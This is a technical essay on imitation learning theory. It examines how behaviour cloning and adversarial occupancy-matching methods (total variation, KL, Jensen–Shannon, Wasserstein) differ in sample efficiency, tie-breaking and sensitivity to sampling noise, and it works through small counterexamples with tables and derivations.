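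The square root applies when recordings outnumber states, and there the two methods separate. A state of probability $\rho(s)$ is missing from all $N$ recordings with probability $(1-\rho(s))^N$. Cloning's expected loss in this class is therefore at most

$$H\sum_s\rho(s)\,(1-\rho(s))^N\le\frac{H|\mathcal S|}{N},$$

because each term of the sum is at most $1/N$. A hundred times more data cuts this bound by a factor of a hundred, and the matching bound by only ten. Xu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Generalization of Adversarial Imitation Learning and Beyond*, an earlier version of the same work, put the conclusion more bluntly than the later paper does: matching is a weak principle that can "generalize poorly even on visited states".

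The experiments that accompany the theorem do not test this claim, because no visited state in them is under-sampled. Xu and colleagues ran total variation matching on a task with 100 equally likely isolated states, two actions and 100 time steps. The gap was 49.5 with one recording and 18.2 with a hundred. Each state has a true frequency of 0.01, and a state that appears at least once in a hundred recordings has a recorded frequency of at least 0.01. The interval rule therefore gives $p=1$ in every visited state.

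Unvisited states account for the whole loss. With one recording, 99% of episodes start in a state the learner has never seen, and picking between two actions at random there gives a loss of $0.99\times0.5\times100=49.5$. With a hundred recordings, the expected share of such episodes is $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$, for a loss of 18.3. Cloning would have done just as badly. Three other matching methods had nearly the same gaps as total variation matching, and those results are not evidence about visited states either.

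A thousand recordings would have been a fair test, because about 46 of the 100 states would be under-sampled but almost all would be visited. Under uniform tie-breaking, the formula predicts a gap of about 6.2 for matching and 0.002 for cloning.

### How solvers break ties

Nobody implements occupancy matching by drawing at random from the set of optimal policies, so it matters what actual solvers do.

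The exact method is a linear program over occupancies. The simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve one, always stops at a corner of the set of possible solutions. In state X the optimal corners are $p=1$ and $p=0.8$. A simplex solver therefore returns either the expert's behaviour or the worst optimal alternative, depending on details such as the order of the variables.

In their experiments on small tasks, Xu and colleagues use a gradient method that keeps a score between $-1$ and $1$ for each state-action pair. In each round, the learner plays whatever policy has the lowest scores, and each score then changes in proportion to the learner's frequency minus the recorded one. The method averages the learner's frequencies over all rounds and converts the average into a policy.

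In state X, each round of going raises the score for going by 0.1 (0.5 minus 0.4) times the step size and leaves the score for stopping unchanged. Each round of stopping lowers the score for going by 0.4 times the step size and raises the score for stopping by 0.5 times the step size. The learner always picks the action with the lower score, which keeps the two scores close together, so it goes nine times for each time it stops. The average is $p=0.9$, the midpoint of the interval. The same arithmetic gives the midpoint in any under-sampled state with two actions, including 0.5 in unvisited states, which is what the reported gaps imply. For this solver, the assumption of uniform tie-breaking predicts the right average.

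This no longer happens if training continues until both scores reach their cap of 1. The two actions then have equal rewards, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule in the code determines whether the learner ends up with the best or the worst of the optimal policies. If the rule picks "go", nothing changes afterwards, and the learner always goes. If it picks "stop", the score for going drops by 0.4, four rounds of going bring it back to the cap, and the cycle repeats, so the learner stops one time in five.

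### What a better tie-breaking rule would fix

In this class of tasks, $p=1$ is optimal in every state, so the expert's own policy always minimizes the objective. The cloned policy does too, since it takes the expert's action in visited states and any action is optimal in the rest. A wrong action can tie with the right one under this objective, but it can never score better.

That makes the failure easy to repair. Among the policies that reach the minimum, the learner can choose the one that makes the recorded actions most probable. Adding the cloning objective to the matching objective with a small positive weight has the same effect, because the matching objective is constant from $p=0.8$ to $p=1$ and the cloning term is best at $p=1$. Either way, the learner chooses the right action in every visited state, and its expected loss falls to at most $H|\mathcal S|/N$. Only the part of the lower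 bound that comes from unvisited states remains, because the learner cannot determine the expert's action there from the recordings or the environment.

The square-root lower bound therefore applies to total variation matching with indifferent tie-breaking. It doesn't show that imitation itself is this hard. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) notes in a footnote that the bound holds for one algorithm, so it is not a minimax bound, which would have to hold for all of them. The paper also restates known results as the number of recordings needed to bring the loss below a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward. Up to constants and logarithms, the lower bound for total variation matching is $|\mathcal S|/\varepsilon^2$, while cloning a deterministic expert needs $H|\mathcal S|/\varepsilon$ even in tasks where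 its errors compound. On these figures, cloning needs less data whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $1/H$.

Other algorithms do better with the same information. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that a learner that knows the transition probabilities and has recordings of a deterministic expert can achieve a loss of order $|\mathcal S|H^{3/2}/N$. This is smaller than $H\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/N}$ once there are more than about $H|\mathcal S|$ recordings. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the learner should keep the recorded actions in this setting. Copying the expert loses no reward as long as an episode passes only through states where the expert's action is known.

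Starting the matching procedure from a cloned policy is an unreliable way to break the tie. The cloned policy already reaches the minimum, so an optimiser that moved only when it could improve would stay there, but adversarial training may not. Its discriminator usually starts with random scores, and if those favour stopping in X, the first update moves the learner away from the right action. Later rounds need not bring it all the way back, since every $p$ from 0.8 up also reaches the minimum.

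Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that learners starting from a cloned policy improved about as fast as learners starting from scratch on eight simulated control tasks, and were unstable on some of them. They attribute this to the untrained discriminator, and the experiments don't show whether ties played any part. They also cite methods that keep a cloning term in the objective throughout training, which is closer to what is needed in the two-state example.

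Xu and colleagues expect the failure to be rare in practice, because few real tasks consist of isolated states that the agent can never leave. I find this argument less convincing than they do, because a tie requires only a choice that doesn't affect which states come later.

The last step of every episode meets this condition, and so does any one-step task, such as recommending a product to customers who arrive at random. When an action affects later states, the later terms of the objective can break the tie in favour of the expert's policy. But those terms, and some measures of closeness other than total variation, can also break the tie against it. The expert's policy is then no longer among the minimisers, so no tie-breaking rule can recover it.

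## How the measure of closeness changes which action is chosen

Under total variation, the expert's policy and the policy that stops in X one time in five score equally well. The expert's policy scores better under some other measures of closeness, but a wrong policy scores better under at least one common measure. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that the choice of divergence matters a great deal when the learner cannot match the expert exactly, and that otherwise every divergence has the same solution. The paper is concerned with policies too simple to copy the expert. In the two-state task, the learner can choose any policy, but sampling noise prevents an exact match.

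The table applies six measures of closeness to the ten recordings, in which the frequencies are 0.4 for X and 0.6 for Y, while the true frequency of each is 0.5. The learner always goes in Y, which is best under all six measures. The figures are calculated directly from the definitions and are not published results.

| Measure | Always goes in X | Goes 90% of the time | Goes 80% of the time | Best probability of going in X |
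|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Squared Euclidean distance | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.9 |
| Largest single difference | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.074 | 1 |
| Forward Kullback–Leibler | 0.020 | 0.062 | 0.109 | 1 |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler | 0.020 | infinite | infinite | 1 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of one distribution from another is the average logarithm of their ratio. The forward version, $\sum\hat d\log(\hat d/d^\pi)$, averages over the recordings, and the reverse version, $\sum d^\pi\log(d^\pi/\hat d)$, averages over the learner's behaviour. The Jensen–Shannon divergence here is the sum of the KL divergences of the two distributions from their average, as Xu and colleagues define it.

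### Squared differences and the largest difference

In a state with true frequency $\rho$ and recorded frequency $\hat d$, a learner that takes the expert's action with probability $p$ adds $(\rho p-\hat d)^2+\rho^2(1-p)^2$ to the squared distance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p=\frac{\rho+\hat d}{2\rho},$$

or 1 if this exceeds 1. For X the result is 0.9. Squaring makes two errors of 0.05 cheaper than one of 0.1, so the learner splits the surplus of 0.1 equally between going and stopping. The expert's policy is no longer among the minimisers.

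More actions make this worse because the surplus spreads evenly over all of them. With nine wrong actions instead of one, the right action gets only 0.01 of the surplus, and $p$ falls to 0.82. The expert's action is still the most probable one in every visited state, because it gets its recorded frequency plus the same share of the surplus as every other action. A learner that always took its most probable action would therefore be right in X.

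The largest-difference measure has ties for a different reason than total variation does. It counts only the largest error, and the learner cannot reduce its error in Y below 0.1. Errors of up to 0.1 in X therefore do not increase the measured difference.

This tolerance can be very wide in larger tasks. With 100 equally likely states and 1,000 recordings, each state appears ten times on average, but in about three out of four such sets of recordings, at least one state appears 18 times or more. If the most common state appears exactly 18 times, the learner has an unavoidable error of 0.008 there. In a state that appears exactly ten times, the learner can take the wrong action 80% of the time without increasing the largest error. Minimizing total variation would require the right action every time in that state.

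### Why f-divergences favour the recorded action

The other measures in the table, and total variation too, belong to a family called f-divergences, which average a convex function $f$ of the ratio between two distributions. Ke, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, and Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, independently used this family to put the main imitation methods in a common form. With the learner's frequency on top of the ratio, the discrepancy is

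$$D_f=\sum_{s,a}\hat d(s,a)\,f\!\left(\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\hat d(s,a)}\right),\qquad f(1)=0.$$

For a pair missing from the recordings, the term becomes $d^\pi(s,a)\,f'(\infty)$, where $f'(\infty)$ is the limit of the slope of $f$ at large ratios.

Consider one visited state and a deterministic expert. Let $m=\rho p$ be the total probability that the learner is in this state and takes the expert's action. The state contributes

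$$\hat d\,f(m/\hat d)+(\rho-m)\,f'(\infty),$$

and its slope in $m$ is

$$f'(m/\hat d)-f'(\infty).$$

The slope of a convex function never decreases, so $f'(m/\hat d)$ cannot exceed its limit and the difference is never positive. Moving probability from wrong actions to the expert's action therefore never worsens the match, and strictly improves it unless $f$ is a straight line from $m/\hat d$ onwards.

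For total variation, $f(u)=|u-1|$, which is a straight line beyond $u=1$. This causes the tie, because once the learner goes in X as often as in the recordings, going more often doesn't change the total variation. For Jensen–Shannon, the slope is $\log\frac{m}{m+\hat d}$, or about −0.59 in X when the learner always goes. For forward KL, the slope is $-\hat d/m$, or −0.8 in the same case. Both slopes are negative for every $m$, so the expert's action is the only solution in every visited state, however under-sampled the state is.

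The same number appears in the discriminator's scores. Ghasemipour and colleagues explain that the best discriminator's raw output $\ell$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's frequency to the learner's. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives GAIL's reward as $\log(1+e^{\ell})$. If the learner goes in X almost every time, the ratio for going is $0.4/0.5$ and the reward is $\log 1.8\approx0.59$. The ratio and reward for stopping are both zero. So although the learner goes in X slightly too often, going still scores much higher than stopping. The total variation discriminator loses this distinction because it gives both actions the same extreme score.

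The result also holds for experts who vary their actions. If the expert went three times in X and stopped once, cloning learns to go with probability 0.75. Minimizing an $f$-divergence gives the same probability, because splitting the state's probability in the recorded proportions makes the ratio $d^\pi/\hat d$ the same for both actions, and by Jensen's inequality equal ratios are best for any convex $f$. Minimizing squared distance instead adds 0.05 to each action's recorded frequency, which lowers the probability of going to 0.7.

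In an unvisited state, every policy adds the same amount, $\rho f'(\infty)$, to the divergence, so an f-divergence, like cloning, gives no basis for choosing an action there. For reverse KL that amount is infinite, so a single unvisited state that the learner cannot avoid makes every policy's score infinite. The measure then cannot compare actions even in states with plenty of recordings. In the two-state task this happens in one draw out of 512. With 100 equally likely states and 100 recordings, it is practically certain. Zhu and colleagues describe a related difficulty early in training, when the learner and expert visit different states. A KL term may then be undefined, and a Jensen–Shannon discriminator may saturate and give almost no gradient.

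Adding a small count to every pair keeps reverse KL finite. The solution in this task is then the cloned policy with the same counts added. If each pair gets an extra tenth of a recording, the learner goes in X with probability $4.1/4.2\approx0.98$. Leaving unvisited states out of the objective also keeps reverse KL finite. ValueDice, a method based on reverse KL, does this when it learns from recordings alone. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking ValueDice* that the cloned policy is one of ValueDice's optimal solutions in a simplified case where only the current step matters.

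A well-known argument gives good reason to prefer reverse KL when the learner's policy is too simple to represent the expert's. Ke and colleagues consider an expert who steers left or right around a tree, and a learner whose steering angle must follow a single bell curve. Forward KL makes the learner cover both routes, so it often hits the tree, whereas reverse KL lets it settle on one. This argument does not apply to a learner that can represent the expert's policy and has only noisy frequencies to work from.

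### Published results on isolated states

Two measures of closeness can be minimised by different policies even when inequalities relate them. Xu and colleagues expect matching methods to behave alike whatever the measure, because norms on a finite table bound one another up to constants and an inequality connects Jensen–Shannon to total variation. But on isolated states, even the rate at which the loss falls with more data depends on the measure. Jensen–Shannon leaves only the errors in unvisited states, at most $H|\mathcal S|/N$ in expectation, while squared distance has the slower square-root rate.

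Their experiments on 100 isolated states compare total variation matching with GAIL and two older methods. FEM, from Abbeel and Ng, measures closeness by Euclidean distance, and GTAL, from Syed and Schapire, measures it by the largest difference. The table gives the imitation gap as a percentage of the maximum reward, with the range over horizons from 100 to 2,000 steps. The last row gives the expected loss for a policy that guesses at random in unvisited states and makes no other mistakes.

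| Method | Measure | 1 recording | 100 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV-AIL | Total variation | 49.5 | 18.0–18.9 |
| FEM | Euclidean distance | 49.5 | 18.2–19.2 |
| GTAL | Largest difference | 49.5–50.1 | 18.7–21.5 |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon | 49.5 | 18.3–18.6 |
| Random guessing in unvisited states only | – | 49.5 | 18.3 |

Total variation, Euclidean distance and Jensen–Shannon all select the expert's action in every visited state because no visited state in these runs is under-sampled. Their agreement therefore does not show that the choice of measure is unimportant.

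GTAL is the exception. In a task where no state has a true frequency above 0.01, the most common state in 100 recordings usually appears at least four times, so errors of 0.03 do not worsen GTAL's objective. Almost any behaviour is then optimal under that objective, and a random choice among the optimal policies would lose nearly half the reward. GTAL lost much less, so its solver must have favoured the expert's actions in visited states even though its objective did not. Its loss of 21.5% at the shortest horizon may include some mistakes in visited states, but the published averages do not separate these from mistakes in unvisited states.

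A thousand recordings would show the difference between the measures. The formulas above predict that, with that many recordings, Euclidean distance would lose as much as total variation with random tie-breaking, while Jensen–Shannon would lose as little as cloning.

### Entropy bonuses

GAIL's full objective is the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus $\lambda$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, with $\lambda$ usually between 0 and 1. Near a deterministic policy, a little randomness raises entropy very steeply, so the optimal policy always gives wrong actions some probability. With two actions, the balance in a visited state is

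$$\frac{1-p}{p}=\left(\frac{\rho p}{\rho p+\hat d}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

In X, the learner stops about 0.3% of the time with a weight of 0.1 and 32% of the time with a weight of 1. With unlimited data and a weight of 0.1, it would still stop on 0.1% of visits, so this error isn't due to sampling noise.

The bonus does much more harm under total variation. All policies from $p=0.8$ to $p=1$ match the expert equally well, so even a tiny bonus for randomness decides between them, and the most random policy is the one that stops most often. For every positive $\lambda$ up to 1, the solution is exactly $p=0.8$, the worst of the tied policies.

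The extra randomness is an error if the expert is deterministic. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead studies experts who maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, and for them a random policy is the right one to learn.

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. If the reference policy chooses all actions equally often, the penalty has the same effect as an entropy bonus. If the reference policy is the cloned policy, which never stops in X, the penalty breaks the total variation tie in favour of going.

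They prove that a learner with this penalty, and another on the discriminator, approaches its target at a rate of $1/N$ in the number of recordings, even for stochastic experts. This is faster than the $1/\sqrt N$ rate of total variation matching, but the two rates measure different things, because the $1/N$ rate is for the objective with the penalties included. The policy that solves that objective can still take wrong actions a fixed fraction of the time.

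### Restricted discriminators

The slope argument assumes a discriminator that can score each action in a state separately. Ke and colleagues note that a discriminator from a limited class measures only a lower bound on the divergence. In the extreme case, where the discriminator ignores actions, every $p$ from 0 to 1 is optimal in X, just as when the recordings contain no actions. According to Zhou and colleagues, matching guarantees performance only on the tasks that the discriminator's class can represent.

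Many practical methods allow any scores but penalise large ones, and the form of the penalty can decide whether the learner stops in X. If every squared score costs the same, the best discriminator's total is proportional to $\sum(\hat d-d^\pi)^2$. That is squared Euclidean distance, which selects $p=0.9$. Zhou and colleagues weight each squared score by how often the expert and the learner produce the pair. With equal weights for the two, and no other limit on the scores, the total is proportional to

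$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\hat d(s,a)-d^\pi(s,a))^2}{\hat d(s,a)+d^\pi(s,a)}.$$

This measure is an f-divergence with $f(u)=(u-1)^2/(u+1)$. The graph of $f$ has no straight section, so before any policy penalty the only solution in X is to go every time. The scores must also lie between −1 and 1, so if the penalty is very weak, the scores for going and stopping both reach the limit, and part of the tie returns.

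Another common restriction limits how fast the discriminator's scores can change between similar state-action pairs. The discriminator then measures the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the distance between two pairs is a fixed amount if their states differ plus a fixed amount if their actions differ. Matching the expert's distribution requires moving 0.1 of the learner's probability from X to Y whatever the learner does, and every stop adds the distance between "stop" and "go". The expert's policy is therefore the unique solution.

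A different cost can reverse this. Suppose the cost is the difference in a car's speed after each action: 50 km/h for going in X, 10 km/h for going in Y, where traffic is heavy, and 0 for stopping. Moving the surplus of 0.1 from "go in X" to "go in Y" has a cost of 4, while moving it from "stop in X" to "go in Y" has a cost of 1. The unique solution is to stop in X one time in five. Zhu and colleagues stress that the cost is a modelling choice that determines what counts as a good match, and in this example it also determines which action is chosen.

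### When actions affect later states

Forward KL divides exactly into a term for states and a term for actions:

$$\sum_{s,a}\hat d(s,a)\log\frac{\hat d(s,a)}{d^\pi(s,a)}=\sum_s\hat d(s)\log\frac{\hat d(s)}{d^\pi(s)}+\sum_s\hat d(s)\sum_a\hat\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the expert's recorded share of each action. The last term is the cloning objective up to a constant. In the two-state task the state term is 0.020 for every policy, because the environment alone decides how often X and Y occur. Minimising forward KL is then the same as cloning.

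The other favourable results in this section also rely on fixed state frequencies. In the slope argument, probability moves between actions while $\rho$ stays the same, which is valid only if the choice of action doesn't affect later states. In a longer task it usually does, and the state term then depends on the policy.

That dependence can be useful. Ghasemipour and colleagues built a method, FAIRL, that minimises the whole sum, so it differs from cloning by including the state term. They concluded from experiments on simulated control tasks that adversarial methods outperform cloning mainly because they match the expert's states.

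But the state term compares the learner's state frequencies with recorded ones, which contain sampling noise, and a wrong action may bring the learner's later frequencies closer to those records. When the learner always goes in X, shifting probability to stopping adds a Jensen–Shannon penalty of about 0.59 per unit of probability shifted. If that shift improved the match at later steps by more than the penalty, the learner would match the records better overall by stopping some of the time.

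## Strictly preferring the wrong action in order to reproduce sampling noise

When actions affect later states, a wrong action can score strictly better than the right one. This happens when the wrong action brings the learner's later state frequencies closer to the recorded ones, which include sampling noise.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* raised this possibility as a conjecture in 2020. The paper proposed MIMIC-MD, an algorithm that copies the expert in recorded states and uses frequencies only for the rest. Its expected loss is of order $|\mathcal S|H^{3/2}/N$ or better. The conjecture is that ordinary matching, whether of states or state-action pairs, cannot achieve that rate. Ordinary matching doesn't use the expert's known action in each visited state, so it may select a different one.

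At the time, the only evidence was that nobody had proved a better rate. The general upper bound shrinks at the slow rate of $1/\sqrt N$, but a better proof might give a faster one. The lower bound that Xu and colleagues proved for isolated states doesn't settle the question either, because it depends on how the learner breaks ties.

Using a task with two states and two actions, Swamy and colleagues proved that for any horizon of at least four steps, total variation matching loses at least a constant times $H/\sqrt N$, with a probability that doesn't shrink as the number of recordings grows. This matches the general upper bound for two states, apart from constants. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that the best achievable loss in two-state tasks with known transitions is of order $H/N$, up to logarithmic factors, so total variation matching is worse by a factor of about $\sqrt N$.

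### A task with one decision that matters

The expert always takes the first of the two actions, "reset". The other action is "stay".

| Where the agent is | Next state after "reset" | Next state after "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, first step | 1 or 2 with equal probability | 1 or 2 with equal probability |
| State 2, first step | 1 or 2 with equal probability | 2 |
| Either state, later steps | Same state | Same state |

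The agent starts in state 2 with probability $1/\sqrt N$ and otherwise in state 1. From the second step on, it earns 1 for each step in state 1 and nothing in state 2, whatever it does there. (One sentence in the paper's appendix attaches the reward to an action in state 2, but the proof uses the reward given here.) Only the agent's choice in state 2 at the first step has any consequences.

An expert who always resets is in each state half the time from the second step on. In a finite set of recordings, the split is rarely exactly even. If state 2 appears more than half the time, the learner can reproduce the excess only by sometimes staying in state 2 at the first step. Swamy and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an expert's flight that happens to pass through some trees. A learner that matches the recordings too closely may fly through the trees much more often than the expert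 normally would.

### The objective

Let $p$ be the probability that the learner resets in state 2 at the first step. Its probability of being in state 2 at every later step is then

$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\tfrac1{\sqrt N}\Big)+\tfrac1{\sqrt N}\Big(1-\tfrac p2\Big)=\tfrac12+\frac{1-p}{2\sqrt N}.$$

Suppose a fraction $\hat d_1$ of the recordings start in state 2, and a fraction $\tfrac12+\delta$ are in state 2 at the second step. Since nobody changes state after that, the recorded split is the same at every later step. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on $p$, the total variation objective is

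$$\Big|\frac{p}{\sqrt N}-\hat d_1\Big|+\frac{1-p}{\sqrt N}+2(H-1)\,\Big|\frac{1-p}{2\sqrt N}-\delta\Big|.$$

The first two terms are the errors on "reset" and "stay" in state 2 at the first step. The last term is the mismatch in state frequencies over the $H-1$ later steps. This term assumes that the learner copies the expert's actions at those steps, which always minimizes the error. Other actions can tie with the expert's, as in state X of the two-state example, although Swamy and colleagues write that only the expert's actions achieve the minimum. These ties don't matter here because later actions affect neither the state nor the reward.

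Raising $p$ shifts probability from "stay" to "reset". At best, this reduces both first-step errors, so their sum falls at a rate of at most $2/\sqrt N$. But raising $p$ also makes state 2 less frequent later. If the recordings contain state 2 more often than the learner visits it, the error at each later step grows at a rate of $1/\sqrt N$, for a total of $(H-1)/\sqrt N$. When the horizon $H$ is at least four, $H-1$ is greater than 2, so raising $p$ increases the total error.

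The learner therefore lowers $p$ until its later state frequencies equal the recorded ones, or until $p$ reaches zero. For $\delta>0$ and $H\ge4$, the unique solution is

$$p=\max\{0,\ 1-2\delta\sqrt N\}.$$

If state 2 appears half the time or less, $\delta$ is zero or negative and the unique solution is $p=1$, because staying would only increase the mismatch.

The discriminator's scores lead to the same condition on the horizon. Suppose the learner always resets and state 2 is over-represented in the recordings. At each later step, the best discriminator gives the expert's action $+1$ in state 1, where the learner's frequency is too high, and $-1$ in state 2, where it is too low. The learner minimises this score. Resetting from state 2 leads to an average score of 0 per later step, while staying leads to $-1$, so staying is better by $H-1$ points over those steps. At the first step, the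 discriminator can penalise staying by at most 2 points relative to resetting, because every score lies between $-1$ and $1$. Staying is therefore better overall when $H > 3$. Since state 1 is the only state with a real reward, the learner is training on the true reward with its sign reversed at the later steps.

### An example with 100 recordings

With $N=100$, the agent starts in state 2 one time in ten. Suppose exactly ten recordings start there, and 53 of the 100 are in state 2 at the second step. The solution is $p=1-2(0.03)(10)=0.4$, so the learner takes the wrong action 60% of the time in a state where the expert took the right one in all ten recordings.

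| Probability of resetting in state 2 | First-step error | Error at each later step | Total, $H=2$ | Total, $H=3$ | Total, $H=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

With two steps the expert's policy is best, with three it ties, and with four it is clearly worse than a policy that resets 40% of the time. At $p=0.4$ the learner is in state 2 with probability $0.45+0.1\,(0.6+0.2)=0.53$, which exactly matches the recorded split of 47 to 53.

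The expert's true split is 50 to 50, so the learner loses 0.03 of reward at every later step. With four steps, the total loss is 0.09. With a thousand, it is about 30 of the roughly 500 the expert earns. Cloning resets every time and loses no reward.

Better optimisation makes the learned policy worse. With $H=4$, a learner that starts from the cloned policy initially has a matching error of 0.18 and no loss of reward. As training reduces the error to 0.12, the loss of reward rises to 0.09, which someone watching only the training objective would not notice.

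If the reward had been in state 2, the same wrong action would have earned 0.03 more per step than the expert earns. The learner does not observe the reward, so it chooses the same action wherever the reward is.

Matching states alone does no better. The learner can't affect where it starts, so the first-step error disappears and $p=0.4$ is the solution even with a single later step. The construction therefore confirms both halves of the 2020 conjecture, although the theorem is about state-action pairs.

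### How much sampling noise is needed

The proof assumes that three things happen together. Both states appear in the recordings at every step, at most $\sqrt N$ recordings start in state 2, and the share of recordings in state 2 at the second step exceeds one half by at least $2/\sqrt N$. The last condition is rarely met, because the recorded share has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt N)$, which makes an excess of $2/\sqrt N$ a four-standard-deviation event. With 100 recordings, it means 70 or more in state 2, which happens about once in 25,000 sets of recordings. The probability stays near one in 30,000 however large $N$ becomes. That is enough for the theorem, which requires only a constant probability, but read literally, the proof makes the failure look very rare.

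The formula for $p$ implies that this error is common. An excess of $1/(2\sqrt N)$, which is one standard deviation, is enough to make $p=0$, and any smaller excess causes a partial error. The restriction on how many recordings start in state 2 is unnecessary, because the first-step slope can't exceed $2/\sqrt N$ in any case. These sharper conditions and the figures below follow directly from the objective but do not appear in the paper.

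| Recordings in state 2 at the second step, out of 100 | Probability of resetting | Loss per later step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | 1 | 0 |
| 51 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| 52 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 53 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| 54 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 55 or more | 0 | 0.05 |

The last row describes 18% of all sets of 100 recordings. In 46% of them the learner takes the wrong action at least some of the time. Averaged over all sets, it loses about 0.016 per later step. Cloning goes wrong only if no recording starts in state 2, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. Its average loss is less than a millionth per later step.

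When $p=0$, the loss over the whole episode is $(H-1)/(2\sqrt N)$. Swamy and colleagues give $H/(2\sqrt N)$, which wrongly counts the unrewarded first step, but the rate is the same.

The starting probability of state 2 is $1/\sqrt N$, so the task changes with the amount of data, but the slow rate doesn't depend on this. If the agent instead starts in state 2 with a fixed probability $q$, the learner stays there with probability $2\delta/q$, as long as that is at most 1, and its later state frequencies again match the recordings exactly. The loss per later step is $\delta$, whatever $q$ is. For large $N$ it averages about $0.2/\sqrt N$, so halving it takes four times as many recordings.

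$q$ does change how concentrated the error is. If every episode starts in state 2 and 53 of 100 recordings remain there, the learner stays only 6% of the time, but it still loses 0.03 per later step. The rarer the state, the more often the learner must take the wrong action there to produce the same shift. The theorem makes state 2 rare enough that the learner always takes the wrong action there, even though the state still has plenty of recordings.

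The relevant noise all comes from the environment's response to the expert's action. Li and colleagues find a similar pattern in their bounds for much more general tasks. With a deterministic expert and random transitions, their bound on the number of recordings grows as $1/\varepsilon$ for cloning and as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for their own adversarial method, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed loss. If the transitions are deterministic too, both bounds grow as $1/\varepsilon$. They interpret the difference as fundamental. Cloning only has to match actions, whereas an adversarial learner has to estimate frequencies that include the environment's randomness.

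Two upper bounds alone can't prove such a gap, since either might be loose. The two-state task provides the missing lower bound for total variation matching. This bound doesn't extend to every learner with access to the environment, since MIMIC-MD avoids the extra error.

### Other measures of closeness

On isolated states, the Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences always select the recorded action. In this task, most of them lose this advantage if the episode is long enough.

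Take forward KL and the same 100 recordings, with ten starts in state 2 and a later split of 47 to 53. The objective is

$$-0.1\ln p+(H-1)\left[0.47\ln\frac{0.47}{0.45+0.05p}+0.53\ln\frac{0.53}{0.55-0.05p}\right].$$

The first term is the cloning objective for state 2 at the first step, and the bracket is the mismatch in states at each later step. At $p=1$ the slope is $-0.1+0.006\,(H-1)$. This is positive when $H-1$, the number of later steps, is 17 or more, so always resetting is then no longer optimal. The objective is convex in $p$ and has a single minimum, at about 0.57 with 100 later steps and 0.42 with 1,000. The minimum approaches 0.4 as the horizon grows. Because of the logarithm, $p$ can never reach zero, so forward KL keeps the learner from abandoning a recorded action altogether, but the learner can still take a wrong action more than half the time.

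The next table gives the corresponding figures for other measures. These are also direct calculations.

| Measure | Later steps needed before the learner sometimes stays | Probability of resetting with 100 later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distance | 1 | 0.43 |
| Total variation | 3 | 0.40 |
| Forward KL | 17 | 0.57 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 24 | 0.60 |
| Reverse KL | Never | 1 |

Reverse KL is an exception because it is infinite if the learner has any chance of staying. Adding a tenth of a recording to every state-action pair keeps reverse KL usable when some states are missing from the recordings, but it also makes the penalty for staying finite. With this change and about 470 later steps, the learner stays half the time.

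The divergences do give some protection that total variation lacks. The total variation objective has the same slope however small the mismatch is, so four steps are enough to cause an error with a hundred recordings or a million. KL is nearly flat around a perfect match, so a small mismatch provides little incentive to correct it. If the recorded number of starts in state 2 is exactly as expected, forward KL abandons the expert's policy only when

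$$H-1>\frac{1}{2\delta}.$$

For an excess of one standard deviation, the right-hand side is $\sqrt N$. With 100 later steps, an excess of this size no longer causes errors once there are more than about 10,000 recordings. So in short tasks with plenty of data, minimizing forward KL usually recovers the expert's action exactly, while minimizing total variation still produces small errors.

However, researchers usually test long tasks with few recordings. The control tasks that Swamy and colleagues use last about 1,000 steps and come with at most 20 recordings. In the two-state task with 20 recordings, one extra recording in state 2 gives $\delta=0.05$, and forward KL then prefers the wrong action once there are slightly more than ten later steps. Real control tasks have many more states and other ways to correct a mismatch, so this example doesn't predict how often the error occurs in them.

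GAIL pools frequencies over time and searches only over policies that don't change from step to step, so the two-state task is no longer a counterexample. A learner that stays in state 2 at the first step would have to do the same at every later step, and those later errors would outweigh any gain. This result depends on the first step and the later steps sharing a state. If the starting positions are separate states that never recur, pooling without discounting leaves the objective unchanged except for a constant factor, and the learner makes the same error after the same number of steps.

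### Why no tie-breaking rule helps

In this example with $H=4$, unlike on isolated states, there is only one minimiser, and it is not the expert's policy. Breaking ties in favour of recorded actions therefore has no effect.

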